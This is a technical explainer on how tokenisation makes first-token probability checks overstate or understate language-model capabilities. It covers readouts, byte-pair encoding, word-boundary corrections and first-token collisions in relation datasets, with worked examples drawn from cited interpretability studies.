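# How tokenisation distorts next-token capability checks in language models

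## What a next-token capability check is, and how text becomes tokens

A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and assigns probabilities to what could come next. It reads and predicts text one token at a time. A token is a unit of text, often a word with its leading space or a fragment of a word. A fixed procedure, the tokeniser, cuts text into tokens from a limited vocabulary.

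Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find which internal parts of a neural network produce a behaviour, and how. Before searching for a mechanism, researchers normally run a capability check, which tests whether the model does the task on prompts with known answers. Most often they measure the first-token probability, which is the probability the model assigns to the first token of the expected answer immediately after the prompt.

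The check takes little compute, but it measures token predictions, whereas researchers want to know about answers. One answer may take several tokens or have several spellings with different tokens, and the tokeniser may split a number into arbitrary chunks of digits. The score can therefore be well above or well below the model's actual ability.

### Why the check comes first

Researchers often study circuits. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) define a circuit as a sparse set of components and connections that recovers a substantial part of the full model's performance on a task. If the model performs badly, there is nothing to recover. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes low performance as a sign that the mechanism is absent or poorly defined. The workflow in *Towards Automated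 Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) accordingly starts with choosing a behaviour, a dataset that elicits it and a metric.

The same point shows up in the arithmetic of circuit evaluation. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, score a circuit $C$ inside a full network $N$ by its faithfulness:

$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$

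Here $m$ measures how strongly the output favours the correct answer, and $\varnothing$ is the network with every component knocked out. If the full network does no better than the knocked-out one, the denominator is close to zero and the ratio is meaningless for any circuit.

A wrong "fail" also does damage, though it is harder to notice. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026), a study of where models encode facts, tests each fact in several task formats and drops it if the model falls below a threshold in any of them. This filter is reasonable if the threshold measures the right thing, but otherwise it removes good material that nobody looks at again.

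*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) shows how easily this could happen. The study tested models in the Chinchilla family on multiple-choice questions. When the researchers scored the letter of the answer (A, B, C or D), only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, did well. The 7-billion-parameter model beat chance only when they scored the text of the answers instead. They concluded that the smaller model has some of the knowledge but can't turn it into the right letter. A synthetic test that needed no factual knowledge supported this, since again only the 70-billion model beat chance. A researcher who wanted to study stored knowledge and checked the 7-billion model on letters would therefore have wrongly rejected it, though rejecting it would have been correct for a study of how models choose letters.

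Failures can also be worth studying. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) ran GPT-2 small, an old and heavily studied model, on indirect object identification. In this task the model must complete a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". It succeeded on 239 of 300 prompts (79.7%). It failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which the object was "the keys", and on 19 of the other 255. They then looked for internal differences between failed and successful runs. This comparison still depends on the capability check, which sorts the runs into the two groups.

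### One check in practice

TransformerLens is a widely used software library for looking inside language models. Its reference page *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer* describes testing the model on the task as a common next step after loading it, and recommends the function `test_prompt` for the purpose. The page for TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.utils module* has a worked example with tiny-stories-1M, a very small model. (The example loads the model through an interface that TransformerLens 3 still supports but has deprecated.)

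The prompt is "Why did the elephant cross the" and the expected answer is "road". The function first prints how the tokeniser split both strings, then gives the answer token's rank (2), logit (14.24) and probability (3.51%). A logit is the model's raw score for a token, before conversion into a probability. Ranks count from 0, so rank 2 is third place. The tokens " ground" (logit 14.51, probability 4.59%) and " tree" (14.41, 4.18%) rank above " road", and " car" (14.22, 3.45%) is just below it. The tokens " river", " street" and the fragment " k" are lower in the top ten, each with a probability between 2% and 3%.

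Some of the defaults affect what the user is measuring:

- The function puts a space in front of the answer unless the answer already starts with one. The user types "road" and the function scores " road". This suits a prompt that ends without a space. A user who switches the default off has to supply the space by hand where one belongs.
- Depending on the model's settings, the function also puts a special marker for the beginning of the text before the prompt. TransformerLens' developers find that this often improves performance slightly.
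- Given a list of possible answers, the function compares them on the next token only. It also accepts a single answer of several tokens.
- It prints the ten most likely tokens and returns nothing. Anyone who wants an average over many prompts has to write that part separately.

The last point matters because one prompt is weak evidence. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo* uses `test_prompt` to verify that GPT-2 small can do indirect object identification. It finds " Mary" at rank 0 with a probability of 70.07%, but adds that a careful researcher would average over a range of prompts.

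### Four readouts

The elephant example includes most of the readouts a check may use. The model converts logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises $e$ to the power of each logit $z$ and divides each result by their sum over the vocabulary.

| Readout | Arithmetic | Elephant prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | $e^{z_{\text{correct}}} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$ | 3.51% |
| Rank | number of tokens with a higher logit than the correct one | 2 |
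| Top-1 accuracy | prompts with the correct token at rank 0, divided by all prompts | 0 of 1 |
| Logit difference | $z_{\text{correct}} - z_{\text{wrong}}$ | −0.27 against " ground", +0.02 against " car" |

The bottom row shows that the result depends on which wrong token the researcher picks for comparison. The model narrowly passes against " car" but fails against " ground". A logit difference of $d$ means that the correct token is $e^d$ times as probable as the wrong one, so −0.27 corresponds to a factor of about 0.76, which matches 3.51 divided by 4.59.

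In indirect object identification, the obvious wrong token to compare against is the other name, which makes the logit difference useful. The TransformerLens demo explains that the prediction after "gave a bottle of milk to" depends on whether a person comes next, whether to use a name, a pronoun or an article, and which name to use. Subtracting the other name's logit from the correct name's isolates the last of these. Over the demo's eight prompts, the average difference is about 3.5, which corresponds to a probability ratio of about 33 in favour of the correct name. The demo also runs each sentence with the names in both roles, which cancels any general preference for "John" over "Mary".

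Comparing the two names leaves the other parts of the task unmeasured. Nanda notes in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* that the comparison doesn't show whether the model ranks a word like " the" above both names.

Different readouts can give very different results for the same model on the same examples. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the task, measured GPT-2 small on 100,000 examples. The model ranked the correct name above the other one 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56, but the mean probability of the correct name was 49%.

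Mueller and colleagues scored models both by greedy generation, where the model's most likely continuation has to be correct, and by ranked choice, where the correct option only has to rank above the other listed options.

| Model and task | Greedy | Ranked choice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, indirect object | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| GPT-2 small, four-option questions | 0.06 | 0.30 |

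Llama has about seventy times as many parameters as GPT-2 small but a lower greedy score on this task, even though both models rank the correct name above the wrong one every time. Llama's greedy failures must therefore be cases where some third token ranked first. In the bottom row, ranked choice raises GPT-2 small's score from 0.06 to 0.30, but guessing among four options gives 0.25 and the test has only 50 questions, so the higher score is hardly evidence of a capability.

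### How the tokeniser builds its vocabulary

Whether " road" is one token or two depends on the tokeniser's vocabulary, which is chosen by a procedure based only on how often strings occur. The most common procedure is byte-pair encoding; Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* lists Llama, Gemma and Qwen2 among the models that use it. Byte-pair encoding starts with a vocabulary of single characters, finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in a collection of text, merges that pair into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a size that the designers chose in advance.

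A toy corpus from Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation* contains "hug" 10 times, "pug" 5 times, "pun" 12 times, "bun" 4 times and "hugs" 5 times. The starting vocabulary is the seven letters b, g, h, n, p, s and u. The pair "u" + "g" occurs in "hug", "pug" and "hugs" a total of 10 + 5 + 5 = 20 times, more than any other pair.

| Merge | Most frequent pair | Count | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
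| 1 | u + g | 20 | ug |
| 2 | u + n | 16 | un |
| 3 | h + ug | 15 | hug |
| 4 | p + un | 12 | pun |

Suppose the designers set the vocabulary size at ten, so that merging stops after the third step. Then "hug" is one token, "hugs" is two ("hug", "s"), and "pun" is also two ("p", "un"), even though "pun" is the most frequent word in the corpus. "Hug" was merged first because its letters also occur in "hugs". With a vocabulary of eleven, "pun" would also be a single token. The rarer words "pug" and "bun" stay split at either size.

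Real vocabularies are thousands of times larger, but they follow the same pattern. Common words become single tokens, rare words and names are split into several, and the cutoff separates some words of nearly equal frequency.

Before merging, the tokeniser divides the text into words. In the version in the University of Washington's *Tokenization* lecture slides, it splits before each space, so the space stays attached to the following word. This is why the elephant prompt becomes "Why", " did", " the", " elephant", " cross", " the", and why `test_prompt` adds a space to the answer. "road" and " road" are different vocabulary items with separate logits. In *Mind the Gap*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and von der Wense (2025) found accuracy differences of up to 11% depending on how the space after "Answer:" is tokenised.

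### From tokens back to strings

When a string takes several tokens, the model arrives at its probability by multiplication. Each factor is conditional on everything before it:

$p(v_1, v_2, \ldots, v_n \mid \text{prompt}) = p(v_1 \mid \text{prompt}) \times p(v_2 \mid \text{prompt}, v_1) \times \cdots \times p(v_n \mid \text{prompt}, v_1, \ldots, v_{n-1})$

This is the chain rule of probability. With the ten-item toy vocabulary, a model that gives "hug" a probability of 0.40, and "s" a probability of 0.10 after "hug", assigns 0.04 to the sequence for "hugs". Likewise, the 2.21% for the fragment " k" in the elephant example is the first factor in the probability of any longer word that the tokeniser starts with " k", and the printout doesn't show which words those are.

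In principle the multiplication makes the tokeniser harmless, because a perfect model would give a string the same probability however the tokeniser cut it. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, measured how far trained models fall short of that. They compared strings that just made it into the vocabulary with strings that just missed the cutoff. Common and rare words differ in too many other ways for a useful comparison, but strings on either side of the cutoff closely resemble each other, so a sudden jump in average probability between the two groups has to come from the vocabulary itself.

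They found such a jump. In a model with 57 million parameters, a string received about 17 times more probability if it had its own token than if the tokeniser had to split it. In a model with 850 million parameters, the factor was about 2.7. The bias was similar at 340 million and 850 million parameters, so there is no clear sign that it disappears with size. However, these are all small models trained mostly on English, and the factor for a current large model could be quite different. In a capability check, two equally predictable answers may therefore get different probabilities because only one made the cutoff for having its own token, even if the token probabilities are multiplied correctly.

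### What "overstate" and "understate" mean

A check overstates a capability when its readout makes the model look better than it is at what the researcher means to test, and understates it when the readout makes the model look worse. If the capability is giving the right answer, the natural standard is the answer probability, which is the total probability of all continuations a reader would accept as correct.

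The definition has to include the researcher's aim, because the same number can be fair for one capability and wrong for another. The 3.51% for " road" seems about right as a measure of whether tiny-stories-1M completes the old joke with its usual word. But if the researcher wants to know whether the model names something one can cross, " river" (2.55%) and " street" (2.25%) also count, so the total is at least 8.31% and 3.51% is too low.

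Which figure to use for GPT-2 small also depends on what the check is meant to test. The mean probability of 49% understates the model's ability to tell the recipient from the giver, because much of the remaining probability can go to continuations like " the" or " them", which don't involve confusing the names. The 99.3% figure overstates how reliably the model will continue the sentence with the right name.

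## The probability of an answer and the probability of its first token

The answer probability is a sum over all the strings a reader would accept and, for each string, over the token sequences that spell it:

$P(A \mid x) = \sum_{a \in A} \; \sum_{v:\, \kappa(v) = a} p(v \mid x) \times p(\text{end} \mid x, v)$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $A$ is the set of accepted strings, and $\kappa$ is the function that joins tokens back into text. The factor $p(v \mid x)$ is the chain-rule product for the token sequence $v$. The last factor is the probability that the answer stops there, meaning that a full stop, an end-of-text marker or something else comes next that leaves $a$ as the complete answer. (The formula assumes that no token runs past the end of the answer. This holds for most tokenisers, because they divide text into words first.)

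The inner sum is needed because the same string can usually be built from several different token sequences. Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2024), in *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*, count 78 ways to build "Hello, world" from GPT-2's tokens. The tokeniser produces only one of them, the canonical tokenisation, but a model that generates one token at a time can produce any of the 78. In practice, most of the probability tends to fall on the canonical sequence. Phan, Havasi and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Tokenization Bias in Language Models*, show that a perfectly trained model would assign the other sequences zero probability, since they never occur in its training data. Real models always assign them a little probability, because the softmax function never outputs exactly zero.

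The outer sum can also count the same text twice. If any new word may follow " New York", the total for " New York" already includes " New York City", so " New York City" should not be listed separately. Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, handle this kind of overlap by dropping the longer sequence.

### What the first token's probability includes

The first-token probability is the total probability of all continuations that start with that token. Vieira and colleagues call this kind of total a prefix probability, to distinguish it from the probability of a complete string.

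Two inequalities follow. Let $v_1, \ldots, v_n$ be the canonical tokens of the expected answer. The chain rule multiplies $p(v_1 \mid x)$ by further factors, none of which exceeds 1, so

$p(v_1 \mid x) \;\ge\; p(v_1, \ldots, v_n \mid x)$

The first token is therefore at least as probable as the one spelling it begins, and the reading can be too high. On the other side, some accepted answers may begin with a different token, so

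$P(A \mid x) \;\ge\; P(\text{accepted answers that begin with } v_1 \mid x)$

The first-token probability leaves out the difference between these two quantities, so the reading can also be too low.

The net error is easy to write down. Let $W$ be the probability of wrong continuations that begin with $v_1$, and $M$ the probability of accepted answers that begin with some other token. Continuations that begin with $v_1$ and are accepted appear in both totals and cancel, which leaves

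$p(v_1 \mid x) - P(A \mid x) = W - M$

In this example with invented numbers, the prompt asks which city Broadway is in and ends with "Answer:". The expected answer is "New York", and the model's probabilities are as follows.

| Continuation | Probability | Begins with " New" | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| " New York" | 0.35 | yes | yes |
| " New" and then another place | 0.25 | yes | no |
| " NY" | 0.12 | no | yes |
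| "New York" without the leading space | 0.08 | no | yes |
| anything else | 0.20 | no | no |

The first-token probability of " New" is 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60. The probability of the spelling " New York" is 0.35, and the answer probability is 0.35 + 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.55. The first-token probability is close to the answer probability only because the 0.25 it wrongly includes nearly cancels the 0.20 it leaves out.

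That luck may not hold on the next prompt. Suppose " New" again has probability 0.60 and the last three rows stay the same, but only 0.10 of the 0.60 goes on to " York". The answer probability is now 0.30. If 0.59 goes on to " York", it is 0.79. A first-token probability of 0.60 is compatible with any answer probability from 0 to 1, because anywhere from none to all of the 0.60 can go to accepted answers, and the same is true of the remaining 0.40. The first-token probability is, however, an upper bound on the probability of the one spelling that begins with that token.

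Averaging over many prompts doesn't solve this. The average error is the average of $W$ minus the average of $M$, which can be near zero even when the errors on individual prompts are large. A researcher who keeps the prompts that pass a threshold will therefore keep some whose estimates are badly wrong. Using the first-token probability can also mislead the search for a circuit that follows the check. A component that makes the model choose " York" over " Jersey" acts after " New", so removing it may leave the first-token probability unchanged. A circuit scored on that probability can then look complete without the component.

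### One-token answers can run on

Even when an answer is a single token, the token's probability can be higher than the answer's, because the space sits at the front of a token and nothing in the token marks the end of the word. In the earlier toy example, the 0.40 on "hug" includes 0.04 for "hugs", so the finished word "hug" has a probability of at most 0.36.

Similarly, the probability of the token " cat" includes the probability of every longer word that the model writes starting with that token. Which words these are depends on the vocabulary. If " category" has its own token, the tokeniser never splits it into " cat" and "egory", and by Phan and colleagues' result a perfect model would give that split no probability. Most of the excess probability should then come from rarer words that the tokeniser does split after " cat".

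Oh and Schuler (2024) compare "I was a matron in France" with "I was a mat in France" in *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound*. GPT-2's tokeniser splits " matron" into " mat" and "ron", so the probability of " matron" is the probability of " mat" times a number no greater than 1. " mat" can therefore never score below " matron", although it is the worse word here. They also prove that word probabilities computed in this way can add up to more than 1. If a model were certain to produce " mat" and then certain to produce "ron", both words would have a probability of 1.

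Oh and Schuler and Pimentel and Meister arrived at the same correction at about the same time. Let $B$ be the total probability, at a given point, of all next tokens that begin a new word or end the text. The probability of the word $w$ is then

$p(w \mid x) = p(v_1, \ldots, v_n \mid x) \times \dfrac{B(x, v_1, \ldots, v_n)}{B(x)}$

Suppose (again with invented numbers) that " cat" has probability 0.30, that a word boundary follows " cat" with probability 0.80, and that a boundary follows the prompt with probability 0.96. The corrected probability is 0.30 × 0.80 / 0.96 = 0.25.

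Multiplying by 0.80, which serves as the end factor in the formula for answer probability, removes the cases in which " cat" is only the start of a longer word. The 0.96 is needed because the "the" that ends the prompt could also be the start of "there". Dividing by it gives a slightly different quantity, the probability of the word given that the last word of the prompt is complete. One run of the model on the prompt plus the answer gives all of these numbers, since the model outputs a full distribution at every position.

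The choice of boundary tokens can make a large difference. Oh and Schuler define words by the spaces between them, so they count only tokens with a leading space as boundaries. But after "Why did the elephant cross the road" the natural next token is "?", which has no leading space. The correction would lower the probability of the right answer because the model correctly gives the question mark a high probability. Pimentel and Meister note that researchers who treat punctuation as a word boundary have to add punctuation tokens to the set. Adding them is nearly always sensible for a capability check.

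*Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* (2025) describes a related problem in training one model to imitate another that has a different tokeniser. Its method uses the numerator of the correction. A very low boundary probability can shrink the whole product to almost nothing, so the method skips any stretch of text where that probability falls below a threshold.

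The two 2024 papers measured the effect of the correction in research on language and human reading, so it's hard to say how large the effect would be in a typical capability check. Pimentel and Meister repeated two earlier analyses and found statistically significant differences in the measured quantities, but reached the same conclusions. Oh and Schuler expect the largest changes next to unlikely spaces, such as where a clause ends and the model gives a comma high probability, and in models that predict word boundaries poorly, for instance because they had little training text.

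The correction also checks only that the word has ended, and the model may continue its answer with another word. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, give the example of a model that should answer "George Washington" but produces "George Washington Carver", the name of an agricultural scientist. " Carver" starts a new word, so the correction counts "George Washington" as finished. A stricter rule accepts an answer only if the text ends immediately after it. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) applies this rule to single digits, so that the probability of "20" isn't counted towards "2". The rule suits models that give only the answer and then stop. A model completing running text will seldom stop right after the answer, so the rule would understate what it can do.

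### From a high reading to a capability

The step from "the first token has a high probability" to "the model can do the task" rests on three premises:

1. The first token of the expected answer has a high probability after the prompt.
2. Most of that probability belongs to continuations that complete an accepted answer.
3. A model that gives accepted answers a high probability on these prompts can do the task.

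The check measures only the probability of the answer's first token. If that probability is high and the remaining tokens are likely to follow, the whole answer has a high probability. Inferring the capability from this requires a further assumption, that a high answer probability indicates the capability. That assumption can fail for reasons unrelated to tokenisation. In indirect object identification, for example, the model may generally assign a higher probability to one of the names.

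Tokenisation makes the second premise false. In the New York example, " New" has a probability of 0.60, but only 0.35 of that, or 58%, completes the expected answer. The check doesn't measure this share, even when its reading is high. If " New" had a probability of 0.95 and a fifth of that went on to " York", the spelling " New York" would have a probability of 0.19.

Yeom and colleagues' data give an idea of how often this matters. They asked nine instruction-tuned models (models with further training to follow instructions) from the Qwen and Llama families short factual questions. In between 16% and 47% of wrong answers, the model had put a total probability of at least 0.2 on first tokens of accepted answers, and this share was higher in larger models. In about four out of five of these cases, the model's top first token did begin an accepted answer, but the model then continued with a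 wrong one, such as "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith".

Llama-3.1 70B, for example, got 1,659 of 3,000 questions wrong, and at least 610 of those answers started with an acceptable token. If its correct answers did too, checking only the first token would have given an accuracy of at least 65% instead of the actual 45%. Because answers were scored by string matching, some of the 610 may be correct answers in a form missing from the list of accepted names, but that is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

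Yeom and colleagues read these errors as cases where the model had the right answer available and failed to commit to it. That conclusion is too strong for errors like "Adam Levine", because their score adds up first-token probabilities. Probability on "Adam" therefore counts towards Adam Smith even if the model would always have continued with "Levine". They acknowledge this limitation, and for part of their analysis they use only cases where the top token began no accepted answer.

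Other researchers exclude the affected cases. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) track how a model's confidence in its final answer changes as it reasons. They discard any reasoning trace in which a different answer at some point shares the final answer's first token, which happens in about 9% of traces on average.

A similar problem arises with multiple-choice questions. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes cases in which the model's first token is a valid label such as "A" but serves only a grammatical purpose. A reply that begins "A common reason is" would be scored as choosing option A.

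### From a low reading to an incapacity

The reverse inference has a similar structure:

1. The first token of the expected answer has a low probability after the prompt.
2. Accepted answers that begin with other tokens have little probability too.
3. A model that can do the task would give accepted answers a high probability on these prompts.

Tokenisation again breaks the second premise. Even if " New" had a probability of 0.10, the model might put 0.80 on " NY". Or it might begin its answer with "I believe the answer is", a failure that the multiple-choice paper also describes.

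Yeom and colleagues show a case with the answer "Saint Basil's Cathedral". The model's probability on first tokens of accepted names was 0.501 in total, but this was mostly split between "Saint" (0.244), "C" (0.131) and "St" (0.115). A check on "Saint" would have picked up less than half of it. (The 0.501 is itself a sum of first-token probabilities, so part of the "C" and "Saint" figures may belong to other places.)

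This kind of splitting seems to decrease in larger instruction-tuned models. Among errors in which the top token began no accepted answer, the most probable correct token held on average 76% of the total probability of correct tokens in the 1-billion-parameter Llama and 99% in the 70-billion-parameter one. In the models without instruction tuning, the share rose only from 66% to 81%. These figures cover only errors, so they may not describe prompts on which the model does well. They suggest that a low reading is least trustworthy for small models and for models without instruction tuning, which are common in interpretability research.

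The third premise is also weaker than it looks, because a prompt may have many good continuations. Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* that a raw next-token probability measures how the model divides its probability among competing continuations, not whether it treats a given continuation as valid. Their example uses a model with 135 million parameters and the word "airplane". The word's probability is 0.0055 after "A computer is not an", where it makes a true sentence, and about 0.00003 after "A computer is an", where it makes a false one. Although 0.0055 looks like a failure on its own, it is roughly 170 times the probability in the false sentence, and there were around 53 plausible continuations. They rescale the two probabilities to allow for the number of alternatives and get 0.58 and 0.001.

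The model may also be able to finish an answer it would not have started. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models the correct first token and let them continue. On English questions whose answers had at least two tokens, this fixed between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. It fixed about two-thirds of the errors where the correct first token had ranked second to fifth, and under a third of those where it had ranked below the top thousand.

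Sok and colleagues accept that giving the model the first token reveals part of the answer. They call such errors "cue-recoverable" to avoid assuming that the model had stored the fact. They also report that the models solve most of these questions without this cue when allowed to reason first, which supports their case. As with the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and its answer letters, whether the low reading misleads depends on whether the study is about stored facts or about how models produce an answer.

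### Rank, top-1 accuracy and logit difference

Rank and top-1 accuracy compare single tokens, so both errors affect them. If " New" has a probability of 0.60, and the wrong answer " New Jersey" accounts for 0.50 of that 0.60, the model will most likely answer wrongly. Yet " New" has rank 0, so the prompt counts as a success. In the Saint Basil case, the wrong token "Mos", the beginning of "Moscow", had a probability of 0.312. The correct tokens had a higher combined probability, but the most probable of them ranked below "Mos", in second place.

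A model that always outputs its most probable token will start with "Mos", so top-1 accuracy correctly reflects what the model will output, but it is a poor measure of how much probability the model puts on the cathedral.

Small losses of probability usually don't affect these two readouts. If " New" is far ahead of every other token, it keeps rank 0 however the rest of the probability is split among " NY", "New" and wrong answers. Near a tie, though, a tiny shift can turn a pass into a failure.

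The logit difference is less affected by the understatement. It is the logarithm of the ratio between two token probabilities, so anything that shrinks both by the same factor cancels. If the correct and the wrong answer each lose a third of their probability to other spellings, the logit difference stays the same. Probability lost to unrelated continuations such as " the" also cancels. If only one of the two answers has a common alternative spelling, the loss does not cancel.

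The logit difference can also be overstated. Suppose that in the New York example " Boston" has 0.10 of the remaining 0.20 and no other spellings. The logit difference between " New" and " Boston" is ln(0.60 / 0.10), or about 1.79. Using the spelling " New York" alone would give ln(0.35 / 0.10), about 1.25, and using the answer probability would give ln(0.55 / 0.10), about 1.70. The first-token value is again close to the right one only because the two errors nearly cancel.

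The worst case is a first-token collision, in which the two answers begin with the same token. If the researcher compares " New York" with " New Orleans", they read the logit of " New" for both answers. The difference is therefore zero on every prompt, even for a model that always gets the city right.

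## Answers of several tokens, and what the first one reveals

Whether collisions such as the one between " New York" and " New Orleans" matter depends on the set of possible answers. The first token is usually enough to identify which of five sports is the answer, but it may do very little to narrow down a university.

### How many answers a first token identifies

Let $C$ be the list of distinct candidate answers. The unique share $U$ is the fraction of candidates whose first token belongs to no other candidate:

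$U = \dfrac{|\{a \in C : \text{no other } b \in C \text{ has } \text{first}(b) = \text{first}(a)\}|}{|C|}$

Here is a list of ten cities, with a tokeniser that gives each word its own token.

| First token | Cities | Number |
|---|---|---|
| " New" | New York, New Orleans, New Delhi | 3 |
| " San" | San Francisco, San Diego | 2 |
| one token each | Paris, London, Tokyo, Boston, Chicago | 5 |

Five of the ten cities have a first token that no other city on the list shares, so $U$ is 50%. $U$ is easy to confuse with $D$, the number of distinct first tokens divided by the number of answers. The list has seven distinct first tokens, so $D$ is 70%.

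Both figures indicate how far a first-token score can mislead. A model might always get the first token right but always continue " New" with " York" and " San" with " Francisco". Tested once on each city, it would score 10 out of 10 on first tokens but name only $D = 7$ cities correctly. A model that mixed up the cities within each group every time would also score 10 out of 10, but would name only $U = 5$ correctly.

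With two tokens instead of one, $U$ rises to 100% on this list. But $U$ only compares the candidates with each other. If San Francisco were the only candidate that began with " San", it would count as uniquely identified, even though the model could still write " San Diego".

### The first-token criterion and its collisions

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced the habit of scoring only the first token to research on how models represent relations between things, in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023). They asked whether a model retrieves some facts through a simple linear map. For the relation "plays the instrument", the map should turn the model's internal representation of "Miles Davis" into one that makes the model output "trumpet". They define a map's faithfulness as how often its top token matches the full model's.

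Their dataset has 47 relations and more than 10,000 facts. They kept only the facts that the model got right, and counted an answer as right if its first token matched that of the correct answer. A collision can therefore let through a fact that the model doesn't know, and then cause the map to be scored as correct for reproducing the wrong answer.

Hernandez and colleagues warned about such false positives, using universities as an example. They also counted the distinct first tokens in each relation with three models' tokenisers. The counts were identical for GPT-J and GPT-2 XL.

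| Relation | Distinct answers | Distinct first tokens, GPT-J | Distinct first tokens, LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's mother | 962 | 380 (39.5%) | 307 (31.9%) |
| A person's father | 968 | 400 (41.3%) | 377 (38.9%) |
| A person's university | 69 | 37 (53.6%) | 35 (50.7%) |
| A company's chief executive | 287 | 208 (72.5%) | 194 (67.6%) |
| A company's headquarters | 163 | 163 (100%) | 152 (93.3%) |

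In 26 of the 47 relations, every answer had its own first token under all three tokenisers. The share of answers with their own first token, averaged over relations, was about 93% for GPT-J and 92% for LLaMA-13B. This average understates the problem because it weights every relation equally, while the mother and father relations alone supply about 18% of the examples.

Hernandez and colleagues describe these percentages as the share of answers that the first token uniquely identifies, but they are values of $D$, and $U$ is lower wherever there are collisions. For presidents' birth years, LLaMA's tokeniser splits off the "1" at the start of every year. One distinct token for 15 years gives 6.7%, although that token identifies none of them. (They left the two year relations out of LLaMA's average and out of its main results.)

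The effect on the capability check is hard to measure afterwards. LLaMA-13B passed on about 614 of 994 examples about mothers, but it only had to match the first token of the name to pass. The names of the 962 mothers begin with only 307 different tokens, so in some of those passes the model may have been predicting a different woman with the same first name.

### Semantically weak first tokens

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) returned to this dataset in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability without the Relation*. They tried to predict which relations have faithful linear maps, using only the outputs that the model's representation of a person, country or company makes likely. They mainly used OLMo-3-7B and studied the 28 relations whose subjects are named entities. For each subject, the prompt listed eight solved examples, one per line, and then the new subject. They took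 the next token as the model's answer.

For 54 of the 91 people in the university relation, the first token of the answer was "University". Rohweder and colleagues call this a semantically weak first token, because producing it is little evidence that the model knows where somebody studied. The eight examples may weaken that evidence further. Of the dataset's 69 universities, 29 have names that begin with "University", so the examples will usually include a few of them, making "University" a reasonable guess for any person.

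It also undermines the faithfulness score. The model's answer is "University" for 59% of these people, so a map that ignored the person and always returned "University" would score 0.59, which is the faithfulness Rohweder and colleagues report for this relation. The match doesn't prove that the map ignores the person, but it means the score isn't evidence that the map uses the person.

For each of the 47 relations, they computed a collapse rate, the fraction of distinct answers that share a first token with another answer. By this definition, it equals $1 - U$. The rate exceeded 25% in 6 relations and was highest for mothers (61%), fathers (58%) and universities (45%).

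The true rates could be higher. The figures for parents are very close to $1 - D$ in the older GPT-J counts (60.5% and 58.7%), so Rohweder and colleagues may have computed that quantity instead. The two tokenisers differ, so the resemblance may also be a coincidence.

Their predictions for individual people were especially poor in the university relation. They blame this partly on names, because the model seems to confuse obscure people with better-known people or organisations that have the same surname. This confusion doesn't come from tokenisation, so scoring the whole answer wouldn't fix it.

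The model may also have already settled on an answer even when several possible answers share a first token. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) tested pairs of concepts that begin with the same token, including 37 pairs in each of two larger models. A readout from the models' internal states retained information that distinguished the complete concepts.

### First tokens that carry almost nothing

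A first token can be even weaker evidence than "University". Rohweder and colleagues at first found perfect faithfulness (1.000) for two relations, the birth years and election years of presidents. OLMo's tokeniser splits " 1743" into a space, "174" and "3". The model and the map both produced the space, and the scoring counted this as agreement about the year.

They fixed it by moving the space into the prompt, so that the next token had to contain digits. Faithfulness fell to 0.74 for birth years and 0.79 for election years. The uncorrected year scores would also have lowered their main result, the correlation between their predictor and faithfulness across the 28 relations, from 0.7355 to 0.416. Even the corrected test is lenient, since "174" fits every year from 1740 to 1749.

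Place names caused scoring errors in another of their experiments, which covered 22 countries. The expected answer for India was "New Delhi", so "Delhi" counted as a miss. For Palau, whose capital is Ngerulmud, the first token was the single letter "N", and a bare "N" counted as a hit. They report that such errors roughly cancelled out for the unmodified maps. But with only 22 countries, each error moves the result by almost five percentage points.

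In some languages, the first token of an answer is usually a single letter. Sok and colleagues' experiment with supplied first tokens gives a rough measure of how much such a token reveals about the answer. They ran it in seven languages on questions whose answers had at least two tokens. The results for Gemma-3 27B in three of those languages were as follows.

| Language | Accuracy without the token | Gain from the token |
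|---|---|---|
| English | 43.3% | 20.1 points |
| Japanese | 35.2% | 12.8 points |
| Russian | 38.3% | 6.6 points |

Without help, the model does better in Russian than in Japanese, but giving it the first token of the answer helps only half as much in Russian. Sok and colleagues think this is probably because the first token of a Russian answer is often one Cyrillic letter, whereas a single Chinese or Korean character narrows down the answer much more. A first-token threshold chosen on English prompts may therefore mean something quite different in Russian.

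### Correct answers that open with another word

The first token can also make a model look too weak, when a correct answer starts with a word that the researcher didn't expect. Suppose the prompt is "The US president during the Civil War was" and the expected answer is " Lincoln". A model might give " Lincoln" a probability of 0.10, " Abraham" 0.70 and " President" 0.08. Its score on the check is then 0.10, although it will nearly always go on to name Lincoln. An article has the same effect. After "She studied at", a model that would complete the sentence correctly may well continue with " the", which lowers the probability of " University".

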